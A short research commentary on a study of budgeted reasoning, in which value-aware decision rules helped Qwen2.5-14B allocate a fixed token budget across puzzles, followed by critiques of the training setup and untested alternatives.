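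Programmed decisions also helped a trained language model in one of their tests. They gave Qwen2.5-14B a limited total number of tokens for a set of puzzles that required following a chain of letters whose length it could not know in advance. Decisions that took each puzzle's value into account gained 13 percentage points over decisions based on difficulty alone. The gain was 2 points on arithmetic problems whose length was visible from the start.

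The main result is weaker evidence for building in such functions than it first appears. In the central test, the training objective ignored the value of the problems, so training did not encourage the network to use value, and its internal state lost some of the information about value that had been present in the input. In a side experiment, the researchers gave valuable problems more weight in training, and the network became worse at solving them. They did not test reinforcement learning that rewarded total points under a fixed budget, which would have been a more direct way to teach the skill.

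The value of each problem was also unrelated to its content. In ordinary work, the content usually shows what is at stake, as when someone asks an agent to delete a database. It has not been tested whether this system would learn to use such cues in training.
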